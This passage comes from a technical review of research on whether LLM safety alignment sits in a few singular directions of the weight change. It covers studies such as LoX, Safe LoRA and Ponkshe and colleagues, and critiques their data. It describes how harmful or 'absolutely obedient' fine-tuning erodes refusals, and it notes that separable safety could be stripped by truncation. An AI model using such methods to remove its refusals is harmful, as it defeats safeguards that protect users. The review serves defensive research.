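The stable rank of the weight changes is low compared with that of noise. The square attention matrices in this model are 5,120 wide, and a random matrix of that size would have a stable rank of about 1,280. But the top directions hold only part of the change. At a stable rank of 40, the top direction has 1/40 of the energy, or 2.5%, and no other direction has more, so the top 20 together hold at most half. At a stable rank of 100, they hold at most a fifth.

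### LoRA and full fine-tuning take different routes

Full fine-tuning spread the safety change across many directions, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman achieved similar safety with rank-1 LoRA adapters, which change each matrix along only one direction. They trained the adapters on the MLP matrices of three reasoning models, using the same refusal data. The adapted models also kept more of their reasoning ability than the fully fine-tuned ones.

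This confirms that, for refusals, a low-rank solution can exist where full fine-tuning produces a high-rank one. It doesn't show that the rank-1 solution is contained in the high-rank one, or that the rest of the high-rank change is inactive. The tests used plainly worded harmful requests and no jailbreaks, so the two kinds of training might also differ in ways the researchers did not measure. When they applied the recipe to an instruction-tuned model instead of a reasoning model, LoRA lost its advantage.

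In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found that the two methods also change the weights differently. They decomposed the whole weight matrix before and after training and looked for intruder dimensions, which are directions in the trained matrix whose cosine similarity to every pre-trained direction is below a chosen threshold. In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions among the ten largest directions at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 when the model was trained on maths.

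The group then reduced the singular values of the intruder dimensions. The models became much better at predicting text like their pre-training data and lost little accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Some of the largest directions had therefore contributed more to forgetting than to the new skill. The effective rank of the updates did not explain the behavioural differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

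Evidence about a safety subspace from a LoRA adapter is weak evidence about a fully fine-tuned model, because LoRA limits the number of directions in which the weights can change and can favour different directions from full fine-tuning. The same applies to evidence from test models whose hidden behaviours researchers planted with adapters.

### Spectra after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported that the weight changes from RLVR are approximately low-rank. They did not find this for supervised fine-tuning or for distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers. The RLVR changes were also one to two orders of magnitude smaller.

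In May 2026, Ye, Dang and colleagues described the spectra in more detail in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an arithmetic puzzle and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, sampling eight answers to each question. They also studied released reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. In almost every linear layer, the first singular value was notably large, and the values after it dropped rapidly and then declined in a long, nearly straight tail that held almost all the energy.

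The two accounts can be reconciled. Cai and colleagues found that the top direction holds a larger share of the change than it does after supervised training, but that share may still be small. Before testing the top direction alone, both groups amplify it until it is as large as the whole weight difference. A direction that holds 4% of the energy, for example, must be multiplied by 5. Ye and colleagues say that without this step the direction would be too small to have an effect. An amplified direction's success on reasoning tests is therefore weak evidence of how much of the original change it makes up.

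Ye and colleagues interpret the steady decline as a product of training rather than random noise, and suggest that the tail supports safety and robustness. The shape alone cannot establish this, because the singular values of a large square random matrix also fall in a nearly straight line, apart from a steeper stretch at the top. Rounding can also add a tail, especially when the real change is small. In the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, Altaf found that 52% of the entries in the weight difference were exactly zero, and that only 3% of the difference's directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

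Ye and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for a dominant first direction, but it doesn't explain why reinforcement learning would differ from supervised training. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of an output vector and an input vector, so it has rank 1. A sum over many tokens can have any rank, and the gradients in supervised training have the same form.

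A further experiment compared rank-1 LoRA adapters trained with reinforcement learning to the top direction from full training. The overall similarity was close to zero. The output directions matched better than the input directions, so the adapters shared something with full training but did not learn the same rank-1 change.

### Where the size lies and where the behaviour lies

A spectrum shows how much energy a given cut-off discards, and it can also show how many directions stand out from noise. In the released model pairs, Altaf counted how many singular values exceeded the largest one expected from a random matrix of the same shape and energy. The average per matrix ranged from 22 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 243 in Qwen3-8B. A monitor that kept 20 directions per matrix would therefore leave out, on average, more than 200 directions that stand out from noise in each Qwen3-8B matrix.

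Altaf's random updates showed that the spectrum gives no information about what those directions do. It may not reveal that someone has subtracted the wrong model, either. Altaf found that an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B did not descend from the main released base model. Their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00, compared with at least 0.99 for true pairs of this kind. Yet the difference between the unrelated models had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, almost the same as the 8.0% for the real update.

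Choosing directions by size did not reliably improve a model. Altaf tested Timber, an editing method by Wu and colleagues that keeps the strongest directions of an update and shrinks the rest. On Qwen3-0.6B, the part it shrinks has only 1.1% of the update's energy, and removing that part had no measurable effect on results for 300 maths problems. Altaf then moved the cut-off so that the edit halved a much larger part of the update. Accuracy on the full set of 1,319 problems was 62.9%, compared with 62.3% for the unedited model. Shrinking every direction evenly by about a quarter, which reduced the update to the same overall size, gave 65.8%.

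Large edits of both kinds appeared to reduce accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions, so even shrinking is not a general improvement. Neither test measured refusals, and a tail with no visible effect on maths could still matter for safety. To find out whether it does, researchers have to remove directions and test how the model responds to harmful requests.

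## Experiments that keep only the strongest directions

A truncation test measures what the strongest directions can do on their own. A researcher takes the base model, adds the top-k part of ΔW to each matrix, and leaves out the residual. The result is the base model when k = 0 and the aligned model when every direction is included. If a small k restores the aligned model's refusals, the top-k part is sufficient for them.

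One variant adds only the residual, which gives the same weights as removing the top-k part from the aligned model, so it tests whether the top directions are necessary. Another adds k randomly chosen directions to test whether the ranking by size matters. Perin and colleagues add the kept part at its original strength, which is a stricter test than amplifying it, as Cai and colleagues do.

### Six directions per matrix restore refusals

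In 2024, Jain and colleagues suggested that if ΔW helps a model recognise unsafe requests, pushing the weights further along ΔW should strengthen its refusals. LoX applies this idea to only the top directions and uses a truncation test to decide how many to include.

Perin and colleagues started from the base version of Llama-2-7B and trained it with DPO on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people compare pairs of assistant answers. They made four aligned models, using 22,500, 32,800, 45,000 and 65,600 examples. They also aligned Mistral-7B, another open model, with the smallest and largest of these amounts. They set k, the number of output directions in each matrix's safety subspace, to what they call the effective rank, the smallest k that satisfies

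ASR(base + top-k part) − ASR(aligned) < 0.01

where ASR is the attack success rate. (This effective rank is unrelated to the entropy effective rank.) They tried k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The Llama model aligned on 65,600 examples needed six directions per matrix, and the other models needed three. Each matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 directions, so six is about 0.15% of them.

Those six directions also hold little of the weight change. In the same model, the top ten account for 38.7% of ΔW's norm on average, or roughly 15% of its energy (the squared norm). The researchers could therefore discard about 85% of that energy without any measured loss of safety.

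However, the measurement was coarse because the group used only the first 100 requests from AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful instructions, to check many models quickly. With 100 requests, the attack success rate moves in steps of one percentage point, so a difference below 0.01 means the truncated model failed no more often than the aligned one. It could still fail on a few requests in a larger set.

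GPT-4o mini, a commercial language model, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. An answer that was garbled or had some harmful content could therefore score 4 and count as safe. The paper also notes that its effective rank is not deterministic, because GPT-4o mini's ratings can vary.

The group did not report what happens when the residual alone is added to the base model. Their result shows that six directions can restore refusals of these requests, but not whether the remaining directions could too.

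### Strengthening the top directions

LoX stands for low-rank extrapolation. Once Perin and colleagues have chosen k, they keep the whole aligned model and add an extra copy of its top-k part, scaled by a factor α:

W(LoX) = W(base) + ΔW + α × (top-k part of ΔW)

With α = 1.25, the top directions have 2.25 times their original strength and the residual does not change. The method requires both sets of weights but no training. Later fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when its data is harmless, so the group tested LoX with both harmless and harmful data.

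The table gives attack success rates for the Llama model aligned on 65,600 examples, after five kinds of further training.

| Further training | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Pure Bad (100 harmful examples) | 63% | 9% |
| Identity shifting (10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant) | 84.3% | 42.3% |

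The model could still learn new tasks. Its accuracy on GSM8K after training was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without, and its helpfulness after Dolly training rose slightly from 2.07 to 2.23 on a five-point scale. Before further training, though, LoX reduced helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79. Some of the strengthened model's refusals were a single word, such as "No" or "None".

LoX's protection was most clearly weak under identity shifting. The 42.3% rate averages three runs of 12%, 38% and 77%, so the protection was also unreliable. For the Llama model aligned on only 22,500 examples, LoX made the result worse under identity shifting, raising the rate from 69.3% to 81.3%, but it helped after GSM8K training, lowering the rate from 47% to 13%. Mistral showed almost the reverse pattern, with large gains under identity shifting but a gain of only three points after Alpaca training. The top directions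 therefore protect some models against some changes, and a successful truncation test did not predict which ones.

Small differences in these results mean little, because the paper reports different attack success rates for the same model after GSM8K training. The rate is 11% in one place and 15% in another for the model aligned on 65,600 examples, and 47% and 53% for the model aligned on 22,500 examples.

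### Directions beyond the first six

Perin and colleagues also varied how many directions they strengthened. The next table gives their results after identity-shifting training, where the rate without LoX was 84.3%. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Directions strengthened | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.6% | 93.6% | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| 100 | 77.0% | 54.6% | 7.3% | 37.6% |
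| 500 | 69.3% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| All | 51.0% | 85.7% | 84.7% | Not tested |

Strengthening 100 directions gave the best result, with rates of 12%, 5% and 5% in three runs. Directions 7 to 100 had seemed unnecessary in the truncation test, but here they probably helped the model stay safe. Part of the gain may come from the size of the change, because strengthening 100 directions adds a larger change than strengthening six at the same α. Size cannot explain all of the gain, however, because strengthening 500 directions at α = 0.75 adds about as much in total as strengthening 100 at α = 1, yet it left the rate at 49.6%.

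For Alpaca, six directions gave the lowest attack success rate, and for GSM8K both six and 100 reduced it to zero. The best k therefore depends on the model's further training, and the attack success rate before that training isn't enough to determine it.

The sweep does not show that the weak directions are noise. The model began to produce nonsense at α = 1.25 when the group strengthened every direction, but only at α = 1.5 when the group strengthened the top six. The group attributes the earlier breakdown to "excessive noise in the bottom-ranks", meaning the weak directions. But strengthening every direction at α = 1.25 adds a change with 1.25 times the norm of ΔW, while strengthening six at α = 1.5 adds less than 0.58 times that norm, because even the top ten hold only 38.7% of it. Relative to its size, the change along the top six directions was more disruptive.

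### Does further training attack the safety subspace?

Perin and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning weakens refusals by counteracting the top directions of ΔW. They measured the share of the total weight change, by norm, that lies in the safety subspace after alignment and after GSM8K training. For k = 10, the share fell from 0.387 to 0.218 in the model with the most alignment data and from 0.431 to 0.170 in the model with the least. The share fell less in the model that kept more of its safety.

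The share would fall even if fine-tuning never touched the subspace. Suppose the alignment change has a norm of 10, with 3.87 of it inside the subspace, and fine-tuning adds a change of norm 14.7 entirely outside the subspace and at right angles to the first change. The inside part is still 3.87, but the total norm rises to about 17.8, so the share drops from 0.387 to 0.218. The drop could therefore come from damage inside the subspace or from a large change elsewhere. The correlation with safety is also based on only four models.

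The group's own measurements suggest another reason why LoX works. The researchers moved the model's weights along two directions, the LoX change and the average fine-tuning change, and measured the attack success rate at each point. The ordinary aligned model was in a narrow safe region, and LoX moved it to a broader one, where the same fine-tuning no longer made it unsafe. Strengthening almost any sufficient set of directions might provide this margin, even if the set didn't contain everything relevant to safety.

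### When the residual changes the result

LoX measured refusals, but for other behaviours the top directions alone can produce a model very different from the fully trained one. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, July 2026) split rank-64 LoRA updates into a "head" (the top 16 directions) and a "tail" (the residual).

They trained two adapters with DPO on the same base model, using artificial tasks whose answers a program could check. One training set favoured tasks that a model can solve directly, and the other favoured tasks that need several steps. They then added either the whole update, its top 16 directions or its remaining 48 to the base model. They tested each version on tasks like those in training, on unfamiliar tasks that required more transfer, and on trap tasks designed to expose shortcuts and overthinking. The table shows the percentage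 of exactly correct answers under the standard wording.

| Added to the base model | Direct run: familiar | Direct run: unfamiliar | Direct run: trap | Multi-step run: familiar | Multi-step run: unfamiliar | Multi-step run: trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.1 | 8.6 | 32.9 | 16.1 | 8.6 | 32.9 |
| Whole update | 22.6 | 6.3 | 50.6 | 21.0 | 1.3 | 46.0 |
| Top 16 directions | 0.7 | 4.8 | 21.2 | 2.6 | 17.5 | 45.4 |
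| Remaining 48 | 15.7 | 8.9 | 31.9 | 15.9 | 8.3 | 29.9 |

The head alone doesn't reproduce the final model. Across the six tests, which include reworded versions, the head-only model's scores differed from the final model's by an average of 20.5 percentage points in the direct run and 12.5 in the multi-step run. The untrained base model was closer to the final model, differing by 10.2 and 11.1 points. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that the head governs the final model's behaviour, because the tail alone leaves the base model almost unchanged.

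The residual therefore has a large effect only when combined with the top 16 directions, so testing it alone would make it seem unimportant. In the direct run, adding it to the base model changed accuracy on familiar tasks from 16.1% to 15.7%. Adding it to the base model plus the top 16 directions raised accuracy from 0.7% to 22.6%.

The group also swapped residuals between runs. When they combined the top directions of the direct run with the residual of the multi-step run, the scores stayed within an average of 3.4 points of those from the direct run's top directions alone, but were 18.3 points from those of the whole direct update. The paper emphasises that the mixed model resembles the run that supplied its top directions. The same result implies that the residual's effect depends on the top directions it is combined with, because the other run's residual could not replace the original.

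One robot controller showed another kind of interaction, in which the weaker directions of its reinforcement learning update had a strong effect by themselves but almost no effect when the strongest were also present. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, and tests the strongest directions and the remainder separately. For this model, the top four directions of each matrix kept nearly all the gains from reinforcement learning. Adding everything except those four lowered performance below the base model on five of six benchmarks. On one of those five, the base model scored 95.4, the whole update 99.0, the top four directions 96.6 and the remainder 51.8.

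Whether a few directions are enough also depends on how the model was trained. On-policy distillation trains a model on its own answers, with guidance from a teacher model. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) kept only the top 1% of directions from this kind of training and scaled them up to the norm of the full update. The truncated model recovered 120% and 115% of the original gain on two sets of competition maths problems. The same procedure substantially reduced the performance of a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Perin and colleagues used only DPO for alignment, so their six directions may be too few for a model that learned to refuse from supervised examples.

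### Whether rare behaviour sits in the weak directions

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues cut the adapter back after every training update, keeping either its top 16 directions or only the rest. In the multi-step run, training confined to the top 16 raised accuracy on familiar tasks from 13.9% to 19.8%, while ordinary training raised it to 32.5%. On unfamiliar tasks, training confined to the top 16 lowered accuracy from the base model's 6.8% to 2.3% in the multi-step run and 1.0% in the direct run. Ordinary training gave 6.6% in the multi-step run and 11.5% in the direct run.

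Training confined to the residual gave exactly the base model's average scores in every category, probably because cutting away the 16 strongest directions after each step also removes most of what the model has just learned. The result provides little evidence about what weaker directions can do in normal training. The repeated cuts may also partly explain the poor results for head-only training, since a low rank alone need not prevent learning. For example, Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught models to refuse with rank-1 adapters.

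Zhang and colleagues suggest from these results that the head contains behaviour shared by many training examples, while the tail contains rare or conditional behaviour. This would matter for safety, because a model might learn to refuse a common type of harmful request from thousands of examples and an unusual type from only a few. Truncation could then preserve the first kind of refusal but remove the second.

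This is plausibly because training adds up many small weight changes. A pattern that appears in most examples repeatedly pushes the weights in the same direction, whereas a rare one does so less often. But the size of each push also depends on how wrong the model is, and the model can still be wrong on a rare pattern long after it has learned the common ones. If those larger corrections add up, even rare behaviour can produce a strong direction.

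The paper's evidence is inconclusive. The group never varied how often a behaviour appeared in training and then looked for it in the spectrum. In one experiment, they attached preference pairs to the wrong prompts, which damaged learning, but they did not measure where the lost behaviour had been. Unfamiliar tasks also differ from rare training examples. One result even suggests the opposite, because in the multi-step run the model solved 17.5% of the unfamiliar tasks with only the top 16 directions and 1.3% with the whole update.

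The experiments included no harmful requests, and the paper notes that its findings may not fully carry over from LoRA to full fine-tuning. The idea remains a hypothesis for safety behaviour. Researchers could test it by planting a rare behaviour and checking which directions restore it.

### Weak directions can carry shortcuts

The evidence that weak directions affect behaviour is better in ordinary text classification. Classifiers often learn shortcuts, which are cues that happen to go with the right answer in the training data. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, toxic labels often occur alongside mentions of particular identity groups, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

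In *Shortcuts in the Tail* (June 2026), Sun and Troitskii fully fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments and three other datasets in which high word overlap between two texts can serve as a shortcut. They measured reliance on shortcuts as accuracy on the majority groups of examples minus accuracy on the minority groups. They then truncated the weight differences, keeping between 5% and 90% of the directions in each matrix.

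In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, at least one cut-off reduced the gap while lowering overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. The gap shrank by 23% to 68%, and the best cut-offs kept between 5% and 20% of the directions. The discarded directions had therefore contributed to the models' behaviour, even though removing them barely changed the average score. A safety benchmark that reports only an average can also miss such a change.

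On CivilComments, keeping the weakest directions instead of the strongest destroyed accuracy faster than it reduced the gap, and keeping random directions gave intermediate results, so the ranking by size mattered. LoRA models trained at fixed ranks did not have both full accuracy and a small gap, so a low rank alone was not enough to remove the shortcut.

Each discarded direction was weak, but together they were not negligible. In the layers that Sun and Troitskii measured, it took 73–78% of the directions to hold 90% of the energy, so keeping only the top 20% discards roughly 30% of the energy or more. The spectra also looked almost identical across datasets, so they did not indicate where the shortcut was.

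Truncation could also have reduced the gap by weakening the whole update, moving the model partway back to its original state. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that each result may combine this effect with selective removal of the shortcut. Their controls do not include a uniformly weakened update of the same size. Altaf ran that comparison on maths problems, and uniform shrinking did better than keeping only the strong directions.

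In another test, they added a marker to every negative film review in a training set, so that the marker alone revealed the answer. On a balanced test set where the marker was uninformative, the fine-tuned model was right only 51% of the time, compared with about 88% for the base model. Keeping only the strongest 5% of directions raised accuracy to 87% and reduced the gap from about 0.83 to 0.04. The model had mainly learned to rely on the marker, so the strongest directions can fail to preserve even the main effect of training.

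Sun and Troitskii did not test refusals or any other safety behaviour, and leave safety training to future work. They do warn that if safety alignment were separable in the same way, someone could remove it by the same procedure.

### What passing a truncation test establishes

LoX's truncation test is good evidence that a few directions per matrix are enough for a model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests, at least in the DPO-trained models it covered. It is much weaker evidence about the directions left out, because a model can have more directions that support refusal than it needs.

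Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal exceeds 2. For a plain request, the top-k part contributes 3 and the residual contributes 1. The signal is 4 in the full model and 3 in the truncated model, so both refuse and their attack success rates are the same. Suppose a jailbreak then reduces the top-k contribution to 1.5 but leaves the residual's contribution at 1. The full model still refuses, with a signal of 2.5, but the truncated model complies because its signal is 1.5. The model therefore needs the residual to refuse the jailbreak, even though removing it doesn't change the response to the plain request.

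The redundancy would be more complete if the residual also contributed 3 on plain requests, because either part alone would then produce a refusal. The top-k part would be sufficient but not necessary, so measured safety would stay the same whether we kept only that part or removed it.

Removal tests can reveal some of this hidden support, but their results also depend on how long the model was trained. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that removing an update's two strongest directions undid its effect on refusals after short training, but undid much less of it after longer training. A cut-off that captures a behaviour in one model may therefore miss part of it in another model trained on the same behaviour for longer.

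## Experiments on whether the directions are specific to safety

Directions that restore a model's refusals might also affect its maths, its tone or its willingness to follow instructions. If they do, a defence that controls those directions will interfere with whatever else the model learns. Researchers have tested this mainly by fine-tuning an aligned model further and comparing the resulting weight change with the directions of the alignment change.

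### How Safe LoRA repairs an adapter

Safe LoRA is for people who fine-tune an aligned model with LoRA and find that it refuses fewer harmful requests. It needs the base and aligned weights but no safety data and no further training. For each matrix that the adapter changes, Hsu and colleagues take three steps:

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get ΔW, which they call the alignment matrix.
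2. Multiply the adapter's update D by a matrix C built from ΔW, which gives a projected update CD.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between D and CD, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. If it is below a threshold τ, replace D with CD. Otherwise, leave D alone.

They take low similarity as a sign that fine-tuning has moved the matrix away from alignment, and hypothesise that this movement causes the loss of safety.

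The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning. The original models had rates between 2% and 7%. Any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, so some of these answers may not have been harmful.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 94.9% | 6.4% |
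| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Same mixture | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| Gemma | Same mixture | 93.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca (general instructions) | 86.7% | 6.7% |

The models kept most of what they had learned about summarising. Their scores for word overlap with reference summaries fell from 50.7% to 49.8% for Llama-2 and from 50.0% to 46.5% for Gemma.

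### What the projection actually keeps

Hsu and colleagues give two formulas for the projection. The exact one is

C = ΔW(ΔWᵀΔW)⁻¹ΔWᵀ

which keeps the part of the update that writes to ΔW's output directions. But if ΔW is square and has full rank, as it usually does after full fine-tuning, the formula reduces to the identity matrix, so CD equals D and nothing changes.

The group nevertheless reports that, after Llama-2 was trained on the 100 harmful examples, the exact version reduced its average harmfulness from 4.66 to 1.18 on a five-point scale. The identity matrix would have left the score at 4.66, so either the weight differences did not have full rank or the result came from something other than the formula, such as numerical error in the inverse.

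By default, Safe LoRA uses a faster formula, C = ΔWΔWᵀ/‖ΔW‖, where ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the energy. This multiplies the part of the update along each output direction uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖ΔW‖, so it weights the directions rather than truly projecting onto them. With singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1, the four factors are about 8.8, 2.2, 0.35 and 0.09. The formula has no cut-off k, but it weights the strongest directions much more heavily.

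The factors also depend on the size of ΔW. If its norm is 5 and the top direction holds 4% of the energy, the largest factor is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, so the formula shrinks every part of the update by at least 80%. This shrinkage alone could undo harmful fine-tuning. In the experiment with 100 harmful examples, the group projected every adapter matrix, and the resulting model scored almost the same as the original Llama-2, which removing the adapter would have restored. Harmfulness was 1.055, against 1.058 for the original, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, was 6.34, against 6.31.

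The summarisation results are harder to explain this way, because the model kept its new skill. But in that experiment Hsu and colleagues projected the updates to only seven of Llama-2's matrices, about 11% of those the adapter changed. A fair test of whether ΔW matters would shrink the same seven updates evenly or project them with a random matrix. Hsu and colleagues instead compared Safe LoRA with other defences.

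The similarity score can also miss harmful updates. If ΔW has singular values 10 and 1, an update split equally between the two output directions scores 0.71, because C scales the two components differently and so changes the update's direction. An update entirely along the weaker direction scores 1, because C shrinks it without changing its direction. Safe LoRA would therefore leave that update in place, however much it damaged safety.

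### One safety direction or several

Safe LoRA assumes that subtracting the base weights from the aligned model's isolates something related to safety, and that the result applies to any later adapter. The choice of aligned model clearly matters. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports that Safe LoRA performed poorly with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model, and therefore used Zephyr-7B instead. The other reference model may matter less. *SafeMERGE* (2025) compared two references for Qwen-2, the base model and a version tuned on 500 safety examples, and found that most projections were identical.

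*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) tested whether the same safety correction works for adapters trained on different subjects. For each subject, the researchers trained one adapter on subject data and a second on the same data plus safety examples, then subtracted the first from the second to get the correction. Corrections for different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.028, while the two adapters for the same subject had a similarity of 0.207. The paper concludes that no single fixed direction can make every adapter safe.

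Low cosine similarity between the corrections does not rule out a larger shared subspace. Two weight changes that write to the same output direction have zero cosine similarity if they respond to perpendicular input patterns. The corrections could also differ because each comes from two separate training runs, whose random differences do not cancel.

Researchers still build on the assumption. *CSULoRA* (2026) treats the strongest input and output directions of ΔW as "practical proxies" for alignment. It splits each adapter's update into four parts, according to whether the inputs and outputs lie inside or outside the chosen subspaces. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses Safe LoRA's faster formula as a baseline.

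### Projecting useful and harmful training

Ponkshe and colleagues (ICLR 2026) directly tested whether the top directions of the alignment change are specific to safety. If they were, a harmful weight change should depend on them much more than a useful one does. The experiments used Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.2 1B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The group fully fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 maths problems, and separately on 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each resulting weight change that wrote to the top k output directions of ΔW, and added it to the aligned model.

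Two controls used the same number of directions. One drew them at random from all the singular directions of ΔW, so it included both strong and weak ones. The other took them from a matrix of random numbers. The researchers also measured the energy kept,

‖PD‖² / ‖D‖²

where D is the new weight change and P is the projection. The energy kept rose in proportion to k and was about the same for the top directions and both controls. Neither kind of training had concentrated its changes in the top alignment directions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from which directions the group kept rather than how much of the change survived.

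The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. GPT-4o mini rated harmfulness on AdvBench from 1 to 5, and the maths score is accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Test | No new change | Random matrix | Random singular directions | Top directions | Whole change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |
| | Maths | 20% | 23% | 23% | 24% | 30% |
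| Llama-3.2 1B | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| | Maths | 13% | 17% | 16% | 21% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| | Maths | 47% | 50% | 50% | 53% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 2.16 |
| | Maths | 61% | 63% | 63% | 64% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| | Maths | 74% | 75% | 75% | 74% | 81% |

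The top directions made harmful training more effective than either control did in all five models, and made maths training more effective in four of them. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are not specific to safety, because weight changes along them have large effects whatever the model is learning.

The top directions may still matter somewhat more for safety than for maths. In Llama-2, the top quarter produced 36% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random singular directions. For maths, the figures were 40% and 30%. Averaged over the five models, the top directions' advantage over random singular directions was 21 percentage points for harmfulness and 10 for maths. This difference is uncertain because the maths gains are small and rounded to whole percentages.

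Some variation in the scores is also unexplained. Llama-2's harmfulness score was 3.03 when the researchers kept 99% of the directions of a random matrix, compared with 3.41 for the whole update. Removing 1% of an update at random should not make that much difference. Rounding in the weights or variation in the ratings could have contributed.

The group checked two other explanations on the smaller Qwen models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within about one percentage point across the projections, so the models had not become generally less capable. The models also refused only 3–6% of harmless requests, so projection had not made them refuse indiscriminately.

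### The experiment with mixed data

A practical defence would remove harmful learning while keeping useful learning. To test whether this was possible, the group trained the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the weight change along the top alignment directions. They report that removing more directions reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy. Compared with removing random directions, maths accuracy fell faster and harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

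The paper's table of results for this mixed data doesn't match that description. According to the text, scores fall as k increases, but in the table they rise. For Llama-2, harmfulness rises from 1.77 with 1% of the directions to 2.74 with 99%, while the whole change gives 3.08. Removing the top 1% should have left most of the harmful change in place and produced a score close to 3.08. The numbers instead fit an experiment that kept the top directions, and the caption describes the projection as "parallel", the paper's term for keeping them.

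The table also lists identical Llama-2 harmfulness scores for the top directions and the random matrix at all five values of k. Different models are unlikely to score identically, so this may be a copying error. The published table therefore cannot confirm the claim about removal, which depends on the paper's plots.

### Measuring overlap between subspaces

Even if the top alignment directions are not specific to safety, another set of directions might be. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a set by comparing the weight changes from maths training, harmful training and alignment. They reasoned that alignment and harmful training have opposite effects on safety, so a safety subspace should appear as an unusually large overlap between their weight changes.

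For each of two weight changes, they took the fewest output directions that held a chosen share of the energy. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain these directions as columns, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers, the overlap is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap equals 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Random subspaces also overlap, because a random direction in a space of d dimensions has on average k/d of its squared length inside any k-dimensional subspace. The overlap expected by chance between subspaces of k₁ and k₂ dimensions is therefore max(k₁, k₂)/d, or about 0.24 for subspaces of 500 and 1,000 dimensions in a space of 4,096.

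All three pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the overlap between alignment and harmful training was not the largest in any layer of any model. The largest overlap was between maths and harmful training in the main comparison, and between maths and safety training in models that the group had trained only on safe responses.

This is evidence against a large subspace devoted to safety, but weaker evidence against a small one. Six directions that were identical in both weight changes would add at most 6/500, or 0.012, to the overlap in the example above. The maths and harmful runs also started from the same model and used the same optimiser, whereas Meta and Alibaba originally aligned Llama and Qwen with their own methods. Altaf's experiment with swapped preference labels showed that a shared training process can produce much of the overlap between two changes, regardless of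 what the models learn.

The safety-only Llama-2 model scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the developer's chat model. Its weight difference came from safety data, but the training made it only slightly safer, so its directions may provide little evidence about effective safety training.

Two further checks gave similar results. The group repeated the weight experiments on a Llama-3.2 1B model that they had made safer with DPO, and found the same pattern. They also tested ten layers of the smallest Qwen model, projecting one at a time, and none separated safety from maths.

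### Overlap in activations

The same group compared activations on 5,000 maths prompts with those on 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. They recorded the activation at the last generated token in every layer and applied the same overlap formula. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths set. The result was the same when they used earlier tokens, and when they replaced the maths prompts with harmless ones from a dataset about refusals.

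Two groups of activations can span the same directions and still be easy to tell apart. For example, two clouds of points on the left and right sides of a sheet of paper can both spread out in two dimensions. Their subspaces are then identical and the overlap is 1, yet a straight line separates the clouds perfectly. The experiment is therefore evidence against a separate subspace for harmful prompts, but not against a direction that distinguishes them from other prompts.

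Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding or removing particular activation directions can change a model's refusals. They argue that such directions work locally, in one version of a model, and do not form a stable subspace that affects only safety.

### Entanglement and completeness

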